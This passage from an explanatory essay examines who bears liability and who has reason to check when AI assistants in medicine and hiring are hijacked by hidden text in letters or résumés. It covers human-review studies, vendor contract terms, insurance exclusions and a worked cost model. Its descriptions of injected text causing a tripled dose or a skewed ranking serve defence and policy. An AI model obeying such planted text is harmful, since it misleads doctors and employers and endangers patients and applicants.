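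Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by 4 points on average when the AI strongly favoured candidates who fitted racial stereotypes about the job, but by 49 points when it strongly favoured candidates who didn't fit them. So a hiring manager who testifies that they barely looked at the ranking may be sincere but wrong. In a case like Mobley's, data on how often managers departed from the ranking would be better evidence.

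The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. Employers have limited reason to rely on such a test, because the paper describes the change as a trend and none of the follow-up comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant.

Participants didn't have to be hiring professionals, although previous hiring experience made no clear difference. A more important limit is that the four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't lead to a worse hire. In the APPLICANT example, however, the assistant puts a weaker candidate first. The AI in the study never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have accepted such a recommendation.

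Participants still chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 rounds. The researchers treated this as a sign of inattention and excluded those rounds. The published results therefore describe people who were paying at least some attention, which an employer can't assume of a manager with hundreds of résumés to read.

### Why a hijack could be harder to catch

All these experiments tested wrong or biased advice rather than advice from a hijacked assistant. The unsafe doses in the London simulation were extreme, but an attacker can choose a plausible error, such as Mindgard's 30 mg of OxyContin. The participants also had reliable evidence, such as the patient's chart or the résumés. A hijacked assistant can misreport that evidence, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

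Errors were also common in the experiments. A third of the recommendations in the London simulation were unsafe, while a doctor might see one planted dose in a career. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment with simulated baggage X-rays, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that observers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

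On the other hand, some hijacks would be easier to catch than ordinary errors. A crude command can produce an absurd result. In Wirth's experiment, for example, an assistant recommended a supermarket cashier for a data science job. Software can also search for hidden text, whereas a hallucination leaves no such trace. But if the attacker were careful, doctors would probably stop fewer than 83% of the planted doses.

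### What the reviewer would need

The London doctors rarely went back to the chart, so the original letter or test result should appear next to the recommendation, not behind a link. Any hidden text in the original still wouldn't be visible, so the doctor also needs an automatic comparison of the visible text with the text the machine reads, as Bush and Gray suggest.

Checking also takes time. If a doctor approves 60 recommendations a day and spends 30 seconds comparing each with its source, the comparisons take half an hour, which may be all the time the assistant was supposed to save. If the hospital required the full comparison only for recommendations involving dangerous drugs or outside documents, and these made up 6 of the 60, it would take three minutes.

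Reviewers must also be able to reject the AI's recommendation without getting into trouble. If a manager has to write a justification for rejecting the top-ranked candidate but not for accepting them, agreeing is easier. Doctors face a similar pressure from the courts, since mock jurors were harsh on radiologists who had overruled a correct AI. Reviewers also benefit from having someone to ask. In the London simulation, junior doctors requested a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%.

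Finally, the deployer should keep a record of recommendations and the responses to them, as Berz proposes. A low override rate could mean that the assistant is excellent or that nobody is checking. A hospital could find out which by putting known errors into a training version of the system and counting how many its doctors catch. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

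The law requires only part of this. The table compares these needs with the AI Act's duties and the conditions of the FDA exemption.

| What the reviewer needs | AI Act, once the duties apply | FDA exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The original document | Not expressly, but reviewers must be able to interpret the output | The doctor must be able to review the basis for the advice |
| A comparison of visible and machine-read text | Possibly, as a security measure under Article 15 | Not required |
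| Enough time | Not expressly, but deployers must give reviewers the necessary support | Covered only by excluding software for urgent decisions |
| Authority to refuse | Required | Assumed, because the doctor makes the decision |
| A record of overrides | Automatic logs, which may not show what the reviewer decided | Not required |

### The "moral crumple zone"

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even if they had little control over it. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and its makers, at that person's expense.

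One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out because the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Elish argues that blaming the operators drew attention away from how others had designed the plant and its controls.

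The doctor who relies on the false kidney summary is in a similar position, because the hospital chose the assistant and the vendor decided how it would handle outside text. The argument applies less well to the tripled dose, because the doctor could have caught that error by checking an ordinary fact about a familiar drug. It applies only partly to the hiring manager, because American law mostly holds the employer liable, although the employer can still fire the manager.

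Oversight rules could complicate liability. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely its overseer followed the vendor's instructions. A vendor could instruct doctors to compare every recommendation with its source, knowing few would have time, and later blame a doctor who didn't. The doctor could respond that the hospital had not provided the support Article 26 of the Act requires.

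The main reply to Elish is that someone has to make the final decision. Patients need someone who has examined them, can notice what the records leave out and is accountable for the result. If doctors had no responsibility for what they signed, they would also have less reason to read it.

This is a good reason to keep the doctor responsible for the prescription, but not to hold the doctor liable for false information that a competent colleague would also have missed. Malpractice law can make this distinction, but only if the court knows the conditions the doctor was working under. The hospital's log may record that the doctor approved the dose after eight seconds, but not that 40 other recommendations were waiting.

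## Contracts, insurance and who has a reason to check

A court can order a vendor, hospital or doctor to compensate an injured person, but a contract can require another party to reimburse the defendant, or an insurer may cover the bill. These arrangements also affect safety, because a company that expects others to pay for a hijack has less reason to spend money preventing one.

### What doctors agree to when they sign up

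Doximity runs a professional network for American doctors, with AI tools that answer questions and write up visits. Under Doximity's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since July, doctors are "solely responsible for independently evaluating all Content before relying on it". They also promise not to use the AI tools for clinical decision support, diagnosis or treatment. Asking the software what dose of an opioid to prescribe would probably break that promise, though letting it write up a visit probably would not.

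The doctor also agrees to indemnify Doximity, which means covering its losses and legal costs if someone sues over the doctor's use of the service. Doximity limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the doctor paid in the previous 12 months. OpenEvidence's *Terms of Use* (2025) contain a similar indemnity and limit its liability to $100. DynaMed (2025), a clinical reference service, requires users to check its AI's answers "by employing human review" and warns that the answers may be "nonsensical, harmful or untruthful".

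An injured patient never agreed to these terms, so the limits don't reduce what the patient can claim from the vendor. They mainly affect how the vendor and the doctor divide the loss afterwards. If a patient won $400,000 from a vendor with terms like OpenEvidence's, the vendor could ask the doctor to reimburse all of it. If the doctor had paid the patient instead, the doctor could recover at most $100 from the vendor.

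The doctor might have a defence, because courts in many states make one party pay for another's negligence only if the contract clearly requires it. None of the three indemnities mentions the vendor's own negligence. But if that defence failed, the doctor might have to pay personally, because malpractice policies often exclude liability that a doctor takes on by contract.

Hospitals can negotiate better terms than a doctor who clicks "accept". *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) recommends careful negotiation to reduce liability, and Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises health care buyers to seek strong indemnities from vendors. Yet Medical Economics (2026) found that many practices sign without clear answers about who is responsible for a clinical error. In a KevinMD opinion piece, *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor*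 (2026), a doctor warns vendors that careful clinicians will lose trust in them once they read the terms.

### What employers agree to

In its *Universal Main Subscription Agreement* (2025) with the city of Chandler, Arizona, Workday promises to defend the city against claims that Workday's software infringes intellectual property, but makes no similar promise about discrimination claims. Eightfold AI's *Master Subscription Agreement* (2025) also includes an intellectual property indemnity but gives no warranty about the results of using the service.

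| Contract | What the customer or user must do | Most the vendor will normally pay them |
|---|---|---|
| Doximity | Evaluate all content independently | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| OpenEvidence | Evaluate the information and take sole responsibility for using it | $100 |
| DynaMed | Have a person review the AI's output | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| Workday, with Chandler | Take responsibility for the accuracy and legality of the data it submits | 12 months' fees, or 24 months' for security and privacy breaches |

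Workday's *The Universal Framework* describes limited liability for most breaches as "a fundamental principle" of the company's business model, but the limits don't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. According to the National Law Review, 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 17% promise that their products comply with regulations.

If a résumé contains hidden text, an employer's duty to reimburse Workday for resulting claims could depend on who uploaded the file. Under Workday's terms, customers who buy through a reseller must cover it against claims arising from "Customer Content", which the Chandler contract defines as data submitted by the customer or people it has authorised. A résumé uploaded by a recruiter meets that definition, but one uploaded by an applicant probably doesn't.

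The Chandler contract also states that it creates no agency relationship. That clause is unlikely to settle the agency argument in *Mobley v. Workday*, because courts look at how the parties work together, and applicants didn't sign the contract. Hirevue's *AI Readiness Guide* says the employer "always makes the final call", and Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* describe AI output as supporting important human decisions, not replacing them. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* expects the Workday rulings to increase the risk of disputes over indemnities.

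### Insurers start to exclude AI

American businesses usually have a general liability policy, which covers injuries to outsiders. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced an optional exclusion for harm arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* mentions attacks that corrupt medical data as a health care concern.

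Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions of the AI exclusion. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and a category that includes defamation. The second applies specifically to a company's products, so it could leave the vendor in the PATIENT example without cover for the patient's product liability claim. The third removes cover only for the category that includes defamation. In July, nobody knew how many insurers had adopted any of them.

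The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's professional services. Technology vendors rely heavily on it, and the Chandler contract requires Workday to have at least $10 million of it. A hospital or employer that asks only how much cover a vendor has might not learn that the policy excludes AI.

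Fenwick compares the change to the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies once covered some cyberattacks because insurers hadn't thought to exclude them. Insurers then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. If a hijacked medical assistant leads to a patient's injury, the injury could be covered by neither kind of policy, because cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury and a general policy may now exclude generative AI.

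Doctors are in a better position for now. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) quotes Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, saying the company has "no exclusion for AI". But she also said some insurers limit cover to FDA-approved uses. That could leave the doctor in the PATIENT example uninsured if the assistant is exempt from device regulation, since the FDA would never have approved it. In Europe, some insurers set lower coverage limits or higher deductibles when nobody has validated a tool.

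Doctronic, the company behind Utah's renewal pilot, has a malpractice policy for its AI. The company told Fortune (2026) that the policy holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz promised "we will take the risk", IT Brief UK reported. This is a welcome contrast to a $100 limit, but an insurance policy doesn't determine what standard a court will apply. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law professor Michelle Mello points out that courts haven't decided whether the AI's maker has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. The policy's value to a patient also depends on how much it pays and whether it covers deliberate attacks.

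### When two precautions are worth having

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), examined accidents that more than one party can help prevent. If the law makes only one of them pay, the others may skip worthwhile precautions.

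Suppose a hijack causes a $1 million loss once in 10,000 recommendations, so the expected harm is $100 per recommendation (all figures here are invented). The vendor can install a filter that costs $1 per recommendation and stops 80% of the harm. A doctor can check each recommendation against its source, which takes $5 worth of time and catches 60% of the remaining harm.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
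|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Doctor's check only | $5 | $40 | $45 |
| Vendor's filter only | $1 | $20 | $21 |
| Both | $6 | $8 | $14 |

The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider, but the best result for society also requires the doctor to check the assistant's output, because adding that check to the vendor's filter costs $5 and prevents $12 of harm.

Whether the check is worthwhile for the doctor depends on how much of the loss the doctor bears. If *s* is that share, a doctor who thinks only about money will check when

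s × harm prevented ≥ cost of the check

Without the filter, a $5 check prevents $60 of harm, so the doctor has a financial reason to check if she bears at least 5/60, or 8.3%, of the loss. With the filter, the check prevents only $12 of harm, and her share must be at least 5/12, or 41.7%. Even if doctors always check, the filter prevents $32 of harm and costs $1, so the vendor has a financial reason to use it if it bears at least 3.1% of the loss.

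A good filter can therefore lead doctors to stop checking while the check is still worth its cost. If the filter stopped more than about 92% of the harm, the check would no longer be worth $5 as a protection against hijacks alone. But the check also catches ordinary AI errors. If hallucinations added another $20 of expected harm per recommendation and the check caught 60% of that too, it would prevent a total of $24 of harm with the original filter in place. The share of the harm a doctor would need to bear to have a financial reason to check would then fall to 20.8%.

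Many doctors will check the assistant's advice even when the law gives them no financial reason to, because they care about their patients, reputations and licences. Malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, which weakens the financial reason to check unless the insurer charges careless doctors more or makes checking a condition of cover.

### When the attacker can't pay

The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter an attacker who expects never to be found or who has no money (Shavell's "judgment proof problem"). The law then has to rely on the other parties to take care, and their incentive to do so depends partly on who pays the attacker's share of the damages.

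In the earlier $2 million example, the doctor paid 10% under several-only liability and 25% when the defendants shared the attacker's part. On these invented numbers, either rule would give the doctor enough reason to check the work of an assistant without a filter, where the threshold is 8.3%, but not one with a filter, where it is 41.7%.

Negligence law can give the doctor a stronger reason to check, because the doctor's share of the loss can grow when the others have been careful. If the vendor installed the filter and the hospital also took reasonable care, a doctor who skipped the check may be the only careless party and, under joint and several liability, could have to pay the whole loss. Shavell's analysis shows that this incentive can work for several parties at once, because each expects the others to be careful and so expects to bear the loss if it alone is careless.

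Several-only liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, weakens this effect when the attacker is missing. If the jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, as in the California bar case, the doctor would pay only 25% of the damages, even as the only careless defendant. The check is worth its cost only if the attacker's share is 58.3% or less.

### How a contract or a quick glance can undo the result

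An indemnity from the vendor or hospital that covers the doctor's entire loss would remove the doctor's financial reason to check. In the example, this would raise the total cost to society from $14 to $21. An indemnity from the doctor that covers the vendor's entire loss would be worse, because the vendor would have no financial reason to install even a $1 filter, and the total would rise to $45.

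In theory, the parties could solve this by bargaining. A hospital that bears the whole loss would pay the vendor an extra dollar for a filter that saves $32. But the hospital has to know that the filter exists and works, and a doctor who accepts standard terms online can't negotiate at all.

A doctor can technically keep a promise to review the output and still prevent little harm. Suppose the doctor spends 50 cents' worth of time glancing at each recommendation and catches only 5% of the remaining harm. With the filter, the total is $20.50, hardly better than with no review. If a court or insurer accepts the doctor's click as proof of a proper review, the doctor gets the same protection as a proper review would give, at a tenth of the cost. If the vendor leaves out the filter because the doctor has promised to check, the total rises to $95.50.

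### Objections to making more people liable

Liability can make doctors too cautious. In the London simulation, doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If the check led doctors to reject an additional 29% of safe recommendations, at an average cost of $25 each in worse or slower treatment, the loss would be $7.25 per recommendation, more than the check's net benefit of $7. Comparing a dose with the original letter should cause fewer needless rejections than general distrust of the assistant, so it matters which kind of check the law rewards.

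Hospitals might also abandon useful tools. An assistant that provides $30 of benefit per recommendation is worth having at a total cost of $14. But patients receive much of that benefit, while the hospital may face most of the legal costs. A hospital that gained only $10 per recommendation and had to pay the full $14 would stop using the assistant. But if the total benefit were less than $14, abandoning it would be the right decision.

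Small clinics and employers can't easily test the AI they buy. OR Manager's *Considerations for responsible AI use and regulation* (2025), which summarises an article in the medical journal JAMA, warns that smaller hospitals may lack the resources to evaluate AI. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2025), a JAMA viewpoint, argues that doctors could use official guidance to shift responsibility to their hospitals. That would be fair to doctors who had no say in choosing the tool, but a small hospital might be no better able to assess it than they are.

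Contracts can make testing even harder. Doximity forbids users to test its services for vulnerabilities, so a doctor who checked how its assistant handles a letter with hidden text would probably break the terms. Eightfold treats non-public information about its product's performance as confidential, which could stop one employer from warning another. Viventium's *AI Contract Language* (2026) lets the HR software company decide "in its sole discretion" whether to release material such as test summaries. Workday shares independent security audits with customers, but an audit of its data protection may not show whether hidden text can change a ranking.

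Vendors may also avoid testing because the results could help someone sue them. Workday has used legal privilege to keep its bias tests confidential, but a vendor without that protection might prefer not to know about a weakness. Courts can reduce this temptation by treating a failure to test for a well-known attack as careless in itself.

### Safe harbours, compulsory insurance and incident reports

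A safe harbour protects a company or professional from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is a limited example, because it suspends some licensing enforcement but leaves patients free to sue. The conditions can also change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it and Doctronic had agreed to focus on core safety data at first and collect evidence on costs and public health later.

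A broader safe harbour could protect doctors from malpractice claims if they compared the assistant's advice with its source. This would give them a strong reason to make the $5 check, but only if the safe harbour required a real comparison and not just a click. A hospital that tests its doctors with planted errors would have evidence of whether they make that comparison. A safe harbour for vendors could similarly require independent tests with hidden text. If it also blocked patients' lawsuits, someone else would have to compensate the patients.

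Compulsory insurance would help with that and with vendors too small to pay for the harm they cause. A startup with $500,000 can't lose more than that, even if its assistant causes a $1 million injury. An insurer that had to pay the full million would have a reason to ask about the filter before selling a policy. In the example without a doctor's check, the filter reduces expected claims by $80 per recommendation, so the insurer could offer a discount larger than the filter's $1 cost.

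Insurers have few past cases to help them set a price. In October 2025, Srivastava knew of no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that insurers might refuse to cover a business at all if they couldn't exclude risks they don't understand. Requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban. Lawmakers could start with a modest minimum of coverage or let larger companies set aside their own money, as Utah does in its pilots.

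Mandatory incident reports would give insurers some of the missing data. Because an attacker may have sent the same hidden text to many hospitals, a report from one could also let the others search their records before anyone else receives a wrong dose.

Hospitals and vendors may hesitate to report incidents if patients' lawyers can use the reports against them. A US federal statute offers a partial model. Since 2005, it has kept out of lawsuits many of the reports that health care providers send to patient safety organisations, while leaving the original medical records available. A similar rule for hijacked assistants could protect the incident report but not the letter or the system's logs, which the patient would need to prove what happened.
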